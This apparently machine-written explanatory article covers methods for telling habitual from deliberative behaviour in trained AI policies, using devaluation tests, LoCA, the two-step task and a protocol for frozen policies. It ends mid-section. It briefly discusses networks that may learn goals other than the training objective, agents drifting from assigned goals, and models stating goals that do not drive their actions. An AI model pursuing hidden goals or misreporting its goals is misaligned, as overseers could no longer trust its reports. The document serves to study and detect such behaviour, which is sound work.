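# Telling reflexive from deliberative behaviour in trained AI policies, and monitoring re-planning

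## What do reflexive behaviour, deliberation and re-planning mean in a trained network?

A policy is the trained mapping from what an AI system observes, and any memory it keeps, to what it does. A chess program's policy, for example, turns a board position into a move. Behaviour is reflexive, or habitual, when training has tied a type of input to an action, so that the input triggers the action without any comparison of consequences at that moment. Behaviour is deliberative when the system predicts, at the moment of acting, what the available actions would lead to and chooses the one with the best predicted result, however quickly it does so.

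Reflexive and deliberative behaviour often look the same on familiar inputs. A self-driving car that stops at a red light may have a learned response to red lights, or it may predict a collision if it drives on. The two behaviours differ visibly when the usual action no longer has its usual result, so the distinction matters most on novel inputs, meaning inputs outside the range of situations that the training covered. It also matters for safety. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system which pursues goals through internal reasoning may have learned goals other than the training objective, and that knowing how networks learn to plan could help people detect this.

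### What is inside a policy

Most current policies are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list on. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each layer is a serial step, meaning a computation that has to wait for the result of the one before it, while the thousands of multiplications inside a layer can run in parallel. In the usual design, every input goes through the same number of layers, so easy and hard inputs get the same number of serial steps.

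A recurrent network also carries some of its internal numbers from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory, and it may run its layers several times before it acts. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues study has three layers and runs them three times per move, so each action follows nine layers of sequential computation. Researchers can add more computation with thinking steps, in which the network receives the same observation again and its actions don't affect the environment.

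In reinforcement learning, the system acts, the environment returns rewards, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by running a forward pass for each piece and adding that piece to its input, so a long answer involves far more serial steps than a short one. Either kind of training may produce weights that hold a large stock of responses, a procedure for comparing possible futures, or some of each.

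### Habits and goal-directed actions

The distinction between reflexive and deliberative behaviour is much older than these networks, and its most careful form comes from experiments on rats. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson set it out in 1985, in work that *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* treats as seminal. For Dickinson, an action aims at an outcome and should weaken when the outcome loses its value, whereas a habit pairs a stimulus with a response and is guided by the stimulus alone.

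In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described the typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters next spoil the pellets for them, either by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand or by pairing the pellets with illness. Then the rats go back to the lever, but no pellets arrive, so they cannot learn anything new about the spoiled food during the test. Moderately trained rats now press much less than rats whose pellets nobody spoiled. Rats with extensive training on one lever and one food carry on pressing. It is the same lever and the same movement of the paw, with a different cause behind it. (Long practice does not always have this effect. Rats that had learned two different actions for two different foods stayed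 sensitive to the change even after extensive training.)

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, define goal-directed behaviour by two criteria. The behaviour should reflect knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences, and the subject should want the outcome at the moment of choice. They use "reflective" for control that considers possible future courses of action, and "reflexive" for control in which past experience of good and bad outcomes shapes the present choice. Their "reflexive" is close to the sense used for networks here. It is broader than a knee-jerk reaction, since a reflexive action may be skilled, complicated and thoroughly learned.

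The experiment's weakness is that it defines habit by a failure to change behaviour. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that an animal which keeps pressing may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble connecting what it believes about the food with what it wants. Its behaviour then looks habitual, although it comes from a goal-directed controller that works badly. The objection applies at least as strongly to networks. A network that compares consequences using a poor model of its environment will also do the wrong thing when the consequences change, and it would be a mistake to call it reflexive on that evidence.

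### Stored values and predictions from a model

Daw and colleagues gave the psychological distinction a computational form, taken from reinforcement learning. Both methods assign each action a value, which is the reward that the system can expect in the long run if it takes that action. They differ in where the value comes from.

Model-free control looks up a stored value. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, write out the calculation for a task with two choices in a row. In slightly simplified notation, after each experience the learner applies

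Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and the next action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. Q stores only a running number for each action in each situation, so it does not record whether the reward was a pellet or a sip of sugar water.

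Model-based control calculates the value when it needs it, from a model of what leads to what. Where the reward comes only at the end, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the situations s′ that the action might lead to, P is the model's probability for each, and the last term is the value of the best action available in s′. Repeating this calculation over a sequence of actions amounts to searching a tree of possible futures.

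Suppose a rat gets a pellet nine times in ten when it presses a lever, and a pellet is worth 1. After enough training, the model-based and model-free methods both value the press at 0.9. If the pellet then becomes worthless, the model-based value drops to 0.9 × 0 = 0 before the rat presses the lever again, while the model-free value is still 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further press reduces the model-free value by a tenth, so it takes seven presses to fall below half its original level.

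Tree search allows quick adjustment, but Daw and colleagues note that searching a deep tree takes memory and time, and that errors can build up along the way. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory.

There is little direct evidence on whether the rat experiment and the computational account identify the same thing. Friedel and colleagues gave 18 healthy men both a spoiled-food test and a task that separates model-based from model-free choices. Men who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, but four dropped out of the food analysis, so the correlation is based on at most 14 people.

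The two methods can also mix. The same study models choice with a weighted value, ω times the model-based value plus (1 − ω) times the model-free one, where ω = 1 describes a pure planner and ω = 0 a purely habitual agent. Dolan and Dayan think the two kinds of control are probably the ends of a spectrum. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* (O’Reilly, Nair and colleagues, 2020) goes further, with a model of the brain in which even a habitual action needs an outer loop to let it proceed. For a trained network, it is therefore probably more useful to ask how far an action depends on predicted consequences, and which inputs it depends on, than to ask only whether the network plans.

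This vocabulary can easily mislead when it is moved from rats to networks. Machine-learning researchers call an agent "model-free" if engineers built it without an explicit model of the environment, which leaves open what the network learned to do internally. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the model-free system as keeping its values in a look-up table, which could be inspected directly. A neural network has no separate table, because its learned responses and any learned predictions sit in the same weights.

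### The theory of fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theory, which Güss and Powell (2026) count among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, draws a looser version of this distinction. It divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive, effortless kind and a slow, deliberate, effortful kind, often called "system 1" and "system 2". Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, object that psychological processes do not divide into one type that is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient and another that is the opposite in every respect. Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) replied in the same journal with *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a dual-process account but quote the objection by Kruglanski and Gigerenzer that intuitive and deliberative judgments are both rule-based and do not differ in kind. De Neys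 (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, keeps intuition and deliberation but rejects the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers, such as the logically correct one in a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. If that assumption held, hurrying people or loading their memory should change their answers considerably. In one meta-analysis he cites, such pressure raised the share of cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. This criticism mostly does not affect the rat experiments, which never used speed or effort as the criterion, but it is a reason not to assume that fast behaviour in machines is reflexive.

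### Plans and search

For a program with an explicit model of its environment, planning is easy to define. The game-playing program MuZero, for instance, runs a search algorithm over its model and picks the action with the best predicted long-run result. That definition is no use for a network in which nobody built a model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a looser one for their study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

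- it forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions
- it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences
- the plans influence what it does

How the network makes the predictions does not matter. All three conditions are necessary. If no plan forms, the system may still choose well, but it has nothing to follow or revise. If a plan forms but does not influence the actions, one could still read future actions off the network's internal state, perhaps quite accurately, while something else drove the behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues guard against this with what they call a causally represented plan: a simple statistical model can extract the future actions from the network's internal state, and altering that state alters the actions to match.

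The condition about evaluation is the hardest to check, and it separates deliberation from habit. Finding a plan inside a network is not enough to show deliberation. Balleine and Dezfouli discuss the idea that habits are chunked action sequences, movements that practice has joined into a single unit. The system represents the chunk's future actions, and this representation drives behaviour, so it would pass as a causally represented plan. The behaviour is still reflexive, because nothing compares the chunk's consequences with those of an alternative when it runs.

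Search is an even stricter notion. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the plan with the highest value. A system might instead hold a single plan and keep improving it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect, with low confidence, that their own Sokoban network does this, because they found no sign that it holds rival plans at the same time or attaches a value to each. Bush and colleagues, who examined a network of the same design, see a strong resemblance to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets in parallel. This disagreement is partly about definitions. Bush and colleagues accept the avoidance or repair of bad plans as evidence of evaluation, while Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires competing plans and a choice between them.

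### What counts as re-planning

Re-planning means replacing part of a plan with different future actions. Suppose a delivery robot plans to go down the corridor, take the lift to the third floor and turn left. If it learns that the lift is broken and plans to take the stairs instead, it has re-planned. If it drops the corridor step after completing it, it has only carried out part of the plan. If it adds "stop at room 312" to the end, it has extended the plan.

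Refining is harder to classify, because the word describes the result, a better plan, but little of how the plan changed. Some refinements are extensions, which fill a gap in the plan, such as which lift to take to the third floor. Others replace an existing step with a better one, and those are re-planning, even if the change is small and happens before the robot has moved. When Taufeeque and colleagues report that their network refines its plan as it computes, both kinds of change may be involved, and a measure of re-planning has to distinguish them.

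A definition of re-planning should not count a change in timing alone as a new plan. Comparing the actions that the old and new plans assign to the same future moments would do so. If a robot waits for somebody to pass, every later action slips by one moment, and the plans appear completely different. Bush and colleagues instead attach the plan to places. They label each square of the board with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. Waiting doesn't change these labels, but carrying out the plan does, because after a push the square's label changes to describe the next one, or to "never". Counting changed labels would therefore confuse progress with re-planning. In one of their examples, the agent re-plans by changing the target to which it plans to push a box. In others, it extends its plan by lengthening a route backward from a target or forward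 from a box.

Whether a system has re-planned also depends on how finely we describe its plan. The robot's wheel movements change whenever it drifts a centimetre, but its destination stays the same even when the lift is broken, because the parcel still goes to room 312. A claim that a system has re-planned therefore means little until we specify which actions count as part of the plan.

Re-planning is also distinct from a visible change of behaviour. A policy with no plan may still swerve around a pedestrian, so its path can change without re-planning. The robot with the broken lift may switch its plan to the stairs while it is still rolling down the same corridor, and an onlooker would see no change. A cue may also trigger a jump from one memorised routine to another. This is re-planning by the definition above because it replaces future actions, but it is reflexive re-planning if the policy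 jumps without predicting consequences.

### Serial steps and predicted consequences

Deliberation and slowness are separate properties, though they often occur together in animals. Tree search takes time, and Balleine and Dezfouli cite a number of studies in which responses start sooner and run faster with experience. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* nevertheless calls it unjustified and too simple to assign the features of automatic processing to habits and their opposites to goal-directed action. In trained networks, one property can occur without the other even more easily, so the table classifies behaviour by each separately.

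| | Action does not depend on predicted consequences | Action depends on predicted consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Few serial steps | A learned swerve | Look-ahead within one forward pass |
| Many serial steps | A long recital of a memorised solution | A plan revised over many steps |

Swerving to avoid an obstacle is the plainest case of reflexive behaviour. After meeting thousands of obstacles in training, a driving policy turns the wheel in a single forward pass when a shape appears in the road. A purely reflexive policy does this even if the shape is a plastic bag and there is a lorry in the next lane.

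A chess network, for example, would be looking ahead within one forward pass if it picked a move because of the position it predicted two moves later. Each layer can process many things in parallel, so a network could in principle compare several continuations at once, and a short look-ahead needs only a few serial steps. The fixed number of layers limits how deep the look-ahead can go in one pass. Computation time doesn't distinguish look-ahead from a reflex, because a network of the usual design takes the same time for both.

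A language model can also take many serial steps without deliberating, as when it recites a memorised solution. If it met a well-known puzzle and its solution many times in training, it may reproduce the solution over hundreds of forward passes, each depending on the one before, without ever weighing where an alternative would lead. The text may even contain phrases such as "let us try another approach", because the memorised solution contained them. The model may recite the same solution even when one condition of the puzzle has been changed so that the solution fails.

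In the remaining cell, both properties are present. A Sokoban network holds a route for a box, computes further over several moves, and then replaces the route because it would leave the box stuck against a wall. Most people picture this when they hear the word "planning". It is the easiest of the four cases to recognise because the revision takes enough steps for an observer to watch it happen.

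## Which changes to a task separate a habit from a plan?

Few policies revise their plans slowly enough for anyone to watch, so researchers can usually observe only behaviour. Behaviour on familiar inputs doesn't distinguish a habit from a plan, because both lead to the same action. Psychologists therefore change the task so that the two lead to different actions. The subject sees the same lever or picture as before, but the outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on the action.

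### Lowering the value of an outcome

Outcome devaluation is the general form of the experiment with the spoiled pellets. The experimenters first train the subject to perform two actions, each of which produces a different outcome. Then they lower the value of one outcome without letting the subject perform the action that produces it. Finally they offer both actions again, deliver no outcomes, and count how often the subject performs each. The second outcome provides a comparison, since a tired or distracted subject will perform both actions less often.

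In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) ran the procedure online with 90 people, who collected gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each. Every choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would add nothing to their pay. They then completed ten more trials in each condition, gold and silver. Participants who kept choosing in the condition with the full container lost a cent each time.

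Participants could not see the results of their choices in these trials, because with that feedback a habit would have started to look like a plan. In the pellet example, seven worthless presses brought a model-free learner's stored value below half, so such a learner would also be holding back by the end of ten trials. Only choices made before such feedback can distinguish the two kinds of control. Gillan and colleagues also hid the results for four trials before announcing that the container was full, so that they would not mistake a reaction to the missing feedback for a reaction to the lost value.

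Passing shows that the expected outcome influences the subject's choice. Gillan and colleagues point out that a failure may come from a strong habit, weak goal-directed control or both.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as valuable as ever and makes the action pointless. The standard measure of the link, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* sets out, is

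ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the subject acts, minus its probability when the subject does nothing. Experimenters train the action while ΔP is well above zero. They then start delivering some outcomes without requiring the action, which raises the second probability, and observe whether the subject stops acting.

*Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* describes a version in which people press the space bar to fill a vase with flowers, and each press has a 60% chance of winning 20 pence. ΔP is 0.6 for three blocks of 120 one-second trials. In the fourth block, free rewards arrive with a probability of 30%, so ΔP drops to 0.3. In the fifth, that probability rises to 60% and ΔP falls to zero, because pressing still wins 60% of the time but people are just as likely to win without pressing.

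Free rewards could also reduce pressing because the subject has had enough, so researchers control for this with a second reward. In one session of the primate experiment in *Controlling one’s world*, the free juice was the same one the animal was working for, and in another session it was a different juice. Either juice can fill the animal up, but only giving away the same juice breaks the link between the response and its reward. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a similar arrangement for rats with grain and chocolate pellets, where the pellet had a 1-in-20 chance of arriving each second whether or not the rat pressed.

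The subject has to experience the new schedule to discover it, so this procedure cannot rule out new learning as devaluation can. A model-free learner that stores a value for waiting as well as for pressing will eventually learn that the two are equal, so slow adjustment is weak evidence of planning. The test may also work poorly in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) conclude that it does not detect habit induction, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. A sensible safeguard, used in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, is to have participants rate after each block, on a scale from −100 to 100, how far their responses prevented or caused rewards. The experimenters can then see whether participants noticed the change.

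### Slips of action

The slips-of-action test adds time pressure and repeatedly changes the values. In the version used in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016), the participant sees a closed box with an animal on the front and learns which of two buttons to press. The correct button opens the box to reveal a different animal and earns points, while the wrong one reveals an empty box. There are six boxes, each with different contents, and training lasts 96 trials.

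The test has nine blocks. Each begins with a five-second screen showing all six contents, with the two that no longer earn points crossed out. Closed boxes then appear for one second each. The participant should press the correct button for boxes whose contents still earn points and not respond to the others. Nothing on a closed box shows whether its contents still count, so the participant must recall what is inside. Pressing for a crossed-out content is a slip of action. The total score appears only at the end, again to prevent new learning.

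The 28 participants pressed on 82.2% of trials with valuable contents and 15.8% of trials with devalued ones. Sjoerds and colleagues call the difference between these rates, here about 66 points, the devaluation sensitivity index. Someone who pressed by habit alone would score near zero.

Somebody who has trouble holding back any response would do the same. To check for this, Sjoerds and colleagues ran a baseline test in which they crossed out the closed boxes themselves, so that participants could decide without thinking about the contents. The response rates were 87.8% for the other boxes and 8.2% for the crossed-out ones, a difference of about 80 points. Participants could evidently hold back when they knew which boxes to avoid, and much of the gap between these 80 points and the earlier 66 probably comes from having to work out what each box contained.

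Three participants had an index around zero or below because they hardly pressed even for the valuable contents. They also did badly in other phases. Sjoerds and colleagues concluded that these participants had not paid attention or had not understood the instructions, and left them out of the later analysis.

### A worked example of the index

An invented example shows what such an index can and cannot separate. In a simulated warehouse, pressing a button under a yellow light delivers tin, and pressing it under a blue light delivers copper. Each press uses a little energy. A display then shows that copper has become worthless. The table gives press rates for four policies before and after this change. The simple index is the tin rate minus the copper rate, both measured after the change. The relative index first divides each rate by its value before the change.

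| Policy | Tin, before → after | Copper, before → after | Simple index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Deliberative | 90% → 90% | 90% → 12% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Disrupted | 90% → 18% | 90% → 15% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Sluggish | 8% → 8% | 8% → 0% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The simple index separates the reflexive policy from the deliberative one, but it wrongly places the other two policies close to the reflexive one. The disrupted policy has hardly pressed for anything since the display changed. The sluggish policy never pressed much, but it stopped pressing for copper completely. Dividing by the earlier rates corrects the sluggish policy's score, although the ratio will be noisy with so few presses. Neither index identifies the disrupted policy, and only the raw rates show that it stopped pressing for tin as well.

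### When the devaluation itself fails

The sluggish case occurs in real data. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, July 2026) reports that some participants never pressed for the devalued outcome, but the standard analysis still classified them as insensitive to its value because they had pressed so little beforehand. The paper's main argument concerns a more common mistake, calling people habitual when they still want the reward.

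Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had trained for three days kept responding for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had trained for one day slowed down. Three later studies failed to reproduce this effect of training. Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, who ran two of these studies, noticed that most participants in both groups had not adjusted their responses, and inferred that a single day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues propose that the food had not lost its value for many of these people, who knew they would not have to eat it during the test and may have wanted it for later.

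In one study, 107 students learned to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount of money. Of the students, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 trained for twelve blocks over three days. They then read that gold would now reduce their earnings, and were tested without rewards. Longer training did not make them less sensitive to the change in gold's value. A statistical clustering put 71 students in a sensitive cluster and 36 in a less sensitive one, though even most of the 36 adjusted somewhat. The sensitive cluster included 40 of the 52 students with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, the opposite of what we would expect if longer training formed habits.

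Participants also tended to change their responses more when the devaluation had worked better. After the warning, they rated how pleasant they found gold and diamonds. The more they preferred diamonds, the more they had changed their responses, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from the two food studies and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the change in liking and the change in behaviour.

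These correlations are modest, so participants may well have had other reasons to keep pressing. The study had no group that went through the old procedure with food, so some of the difference may come from using money and a written warning. Participants could also take their time, and the researchers think that people with enough time can suppress a habit. The experiment therefore cannot show that no habits had formed, let alone that habits never explain persistence. But a person who still wants the gold and works for it is clearly acting for a goal, even though the usual scoring counts this as a habit.

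*Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment that supports the same point. A cue that people associated with lemonade prompted them to work for it. Researchers then made the lemonade taste bad. The cue no longer had this effect when people had to drink the lemonade right after the test, but it still did when they could delay drinking it.

An experimenter should first check that each individual subject registered the change, because a group's average can drop sharply even when only some members have reacted. Gillan and colleagues gave their participants four seconds to grab coins of either kind with the mouse. Anyone who still collects the worthless kind either has not registered that those coins lost their value or does not care.

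An experimenter can also ask a language model what its goal is. *Technical Report* (2025), which evaluates whether language-model agents drift away from an assigned goal, compares the goals that models state at the end of a simulation with what they did. In runs where the goal had switched partway through, drift in stated goals and drift in behaviour tended to rise together. An agent that now states a different goal is not necessarily acting out of habit, since it may be pursuing the new goal deliberately. Statements are weaker evidence than choices, though, because a model may state a goal that does not influence its actions.

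### Local Change Adaptation

Reinforcement-learning researchers have a version of devaluation for agents that are still learning, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) call Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) in *The LoCA Regret*. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. An agent can enter the zone around T1 but not leave it, so an agent that starts there never sees the rest of the environment.

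| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 1 the best policy is to head for T1 from almost everywhere. In the grid world that van Seijen and colleagues use, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 3%, so an agent should accept up to 22 extra steps for a reward twice as large. In phase 2 the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the same calculation favours T2. The agent can discover this drop, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. With a good model, it can work out that it should go to T2 from nearly everywhere outside the zone. An agent that relies on stored values keeps heading for T1, because nothing has changed the values it stored for distant positions.

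The original score measures how much further training the agent needs in phase 3:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of test episodes at the i-th evaluation in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that has already adapted by the start of phase 3 scores zero. On a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, MuZero did not switch to T2 at once, even with its search. Its best score was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method.

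In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) kept the task but criticised the score. It depends on arbitrary settings, such as the time limit and the evaluation's starting points. If the agent's movements are partly random, even a perfect policy will sometimes end up at T1, so it may not score zero. More seriously, the score comes from phase 3, when the agent can see the whole environment again and almost any method will eventually adapt. Some methods relearn quickly because they explore well or represent their inputs well, so a regret of 2,000 instead of 7,000 is poor evidence that a method is closer to planning.

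Their simplified version classifies a method as adaptive or non-adaptive. In each phase, they measure the average reward from starting points across the environment and compare it with the best achievable. A method is adaptive if it comes close to the best in phases 1 and 2, and non-adaptive if it does so in phase 1 but not in phase 2. If it fails phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 is optional and helps diagnose a failure in phase 2. A method that also does badly in phase 3 may be unable to learn the changed task at all, or its learning rate may have shrunk too far for it to learn anything new.

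PlaNet and DreamerV2, two methods that learn a model of the environment from images, both failed this test on a task with a jointed arm. Wan and colleagues built three small methods for a grid world. All three had an explicit model and did equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2. One of the others updated only the value of its current position, so what it learned about T1 didn't change the values of other positions. The third had a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would keep behaving as it had in phase 1. An agent can therefore fail the test even though it has a model, because it plans badly with it. Sarsa, which has no model, got more reward in phase 2 than the two methods that failed to adapt. It kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing.

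DreamerV2 failed because of how it stored experience. When it kept its old records, they contradicted the new reward at T1, and it continued to overestimate that reward. When the experimenters cleared the records, it learned the new reward but forgot the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solved this by deleting an old record only when a new one came from the same neighbourhood. With that change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a third deep-learning method all adapted.

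The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 therefore concern methods from 2019 and 2020 as people trained them then, and do not establish a limit on what learned models can do. The arm in the repaired version needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and the researchers do not claim that the repair will work on larger tasks. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) has since proposed two harder versions of LoCA, one with random rewards and one in which the environment's response to actions also changes.

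### What changes when the weights are frozen

In a LoCA experiment, the agent learns between evaluations, and its weights are fixed only during them. The weights of a finished policy never change, so its behaviour is described by π(a | x, m), the probability of action a given the current input x and the memory m. If an experimenter makes copper worthless but leaves x and m unchanged, these probabilities stay the same however well the policy plans, so the test would classify every such policy as reflexive.

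The new value has to reach a frozen policy through its input or its memory. The experimenter could show the value on a display in the environment or state it in a language model's prompt. If the policy has memory, the experimenter could instead start it beside T1, let it collect the reduced reward, and then move it to the middle of the environment with its memory intact. A deliberative policy that remembers the reduced reward should then head for T2.

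The policy must also be able to use the information. If the price display showed the same number throughout training, nothing would have taught the network to use it, so ignoring it now is no sign of habit. If copper was often worthless in training, the policy may have learned to leave the button alone whenever the display shows zero, and doing so in the test could itself be a habit. The test should therefore combine values and situations that each occurred in training, but never together.

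A policy with frozen weights can still learn during the test. A recurrent network can change its behaviour after five unrewarded presses because its memory carries information about them, and a language model can do the same using its context. So the experimenter still has to hide the outcomes, and should restore the memory to the same state before every trial.

### A protocol for frozen policies

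The following procedure combines these precautions. It uses the warehouse example, but the same steps apply to a robot, a game-playing agent or a language model with tools.

1. **Establish competence.** Confirm that the policy gets both copper and tin reliably while both are valuable, at similar rates. If it can't, stop, as in LoCA when an agent fails phase 1.
2. **Choose how the new value arrives.** Write down which part of the input or memory carries it, and confirm that training gave the policy a reason to use that part.
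3. **Check that the policy registers the change.** Offer it copper and tin side by side, one step away, with copper worthless. It should take the tin. Run this check in separate episodes, so that nothing from it remains in memory during the main test.
4. **Change one value and test at a distance.** Put the policy where it must act several steps before the copper or tin arrives. Deliver no outcomes and record the first choice separately from later ones.
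5. **Run a control for perception.** Change the display just as much without changing what copper or tin is worth, for instance by altering the price of something irrelevant. If behaviour shifts here too, the policy is reacting to an unfamiliar picture.
6. **Run a control for difficulty.** Build a layout in which tin has been the better choice all along, with routes of the same length and as many obstacles. A policy that fails here lacks the skill to do what the main test requires.
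7. **Run a control for holding back.** If the right response is to do nothing, mark the button itself as forbidden in some trials, like the crossed-out boxes in the baseline test.
8. **Repeat with the roles exchanged.** Devalue tin instead of copper, so that a fixed preference for one of them can't pass for sensitivity.
9. **Report every rate.** Give the rates before and after the change for each policy and each layout, with the index beside them.

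*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent whose behaviour is directed at a goal may still fail consistently because it lacks the capability. The study therefore alters the agent's grid world in ways that keep the task equally hard, and checks whether behaviour stays the same. Mirroring or rotating a warehouse would serve the same purpose, provided the policy copes with mirrored layouts when no value has changed.

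If a policy registers the change, passes the controls and still presses for worthless copper, its behaviour is probably reflexive in that situation. If it fails the registration check or a control, the result is inconclusive. A policy that adjusts when the copper is two steps away but persists when it is ten steps away could be a planner that looks only a short way ahead, so it is worth running the main test at several distances before calling the behaviour a habit.

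## Can a trained habit pass a test for planning?

A devaluation test yields only a few informative choices. The two-step task changes values a little on every trial, so hundreds of choices can be informative. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed it for people, and other researchers have since given it to recurrent networks and language models. Its results are easy to misread because some habits produce the same choices as planning.

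### How the two-step task works

Each trial has two stages. In the first, the participant chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state X 70% of the time (the common transition) and to state Y 30% of the time (the rare one), while B does the reverse. In the second stage, the participant chooses between two options available in that state, each of which pays money with some probability. The payment probabilities drift slowly during the experiment, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

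Suppose that X is currently worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.4. Then

A = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

B = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

The participant picks A, lands in Y through a rare transition, and wins money there. This raises the value of Y to 0.9, so

A = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

B = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87

A planner now switches to B, because B leads to Y more reliably. A model-free learner that credits the reward to its first choice raises the stored value of A, leaves B's value unchanged, and repeats A.

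A single trial proves little because the planner's choice depends on the learning rate. The jump from 0.4 to 0.9 requires a learning rate of about 0.83. With a learning rate of 0.5, Y would only reach 0.7, and the planner would still prefer A by 0.77 to 0.73. Researchers therefore use many trials to calculate the stay probability, which is how often the participant repeats the first choice after each combination of events.

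| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stays more | Stays more |
| Common transition, no reward | Stays less | Stays less |
| Rare transition, reward | Stays more | Stays less |
| Rare transition, no reward | Stays less | Stays more |

For the planner, the effect of a reward depends on the transition that came before it. This statistical interaction between reward and transition is the standard sign of model-based control in this task.

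Seventeen people did about 200 trials each, choosing between meaningless Tibetan characters at the first stage, and they showed both patterns. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 of them and the interaction in 10. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two kinds of control and found a median weight of 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

### A false sign of planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several artificial agents on the task to test what can be inferred from these patterns. On the original version, a planner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choice wins on 50%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no gain from planning. Training a network for reward on this version would therefore do little to encourage planning, so a low planning score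 would be weak evidence about what the training method can produce.

Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version of the task in which planning increases reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each second-stage state offers a single action. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. On this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

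The model-free learner now also showed the planner's interaction, even though it never used the transition to update its values. Suppose X is the good state, so A is the correct choice. After choosing A, the learner gets either a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). After choosing B, it gets one of these on only 20% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2). The learner is more likely to choose correctly when it already values A well above B, and one more outcome seldom overturns a large gap. It therefore repeats its choice more often after those two kinds of trial, as a planner does.

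The analysis can correct for this with an extra term that records whether the first choice was the one that usually leads to the better state. With this term, the interaction disappeared for the model-free learner. It shrank by about a third for the planner but remained clear. In a version with drifting reward probabilities, the term also had to record how much better the good state was.

### Habits that respond to recent events

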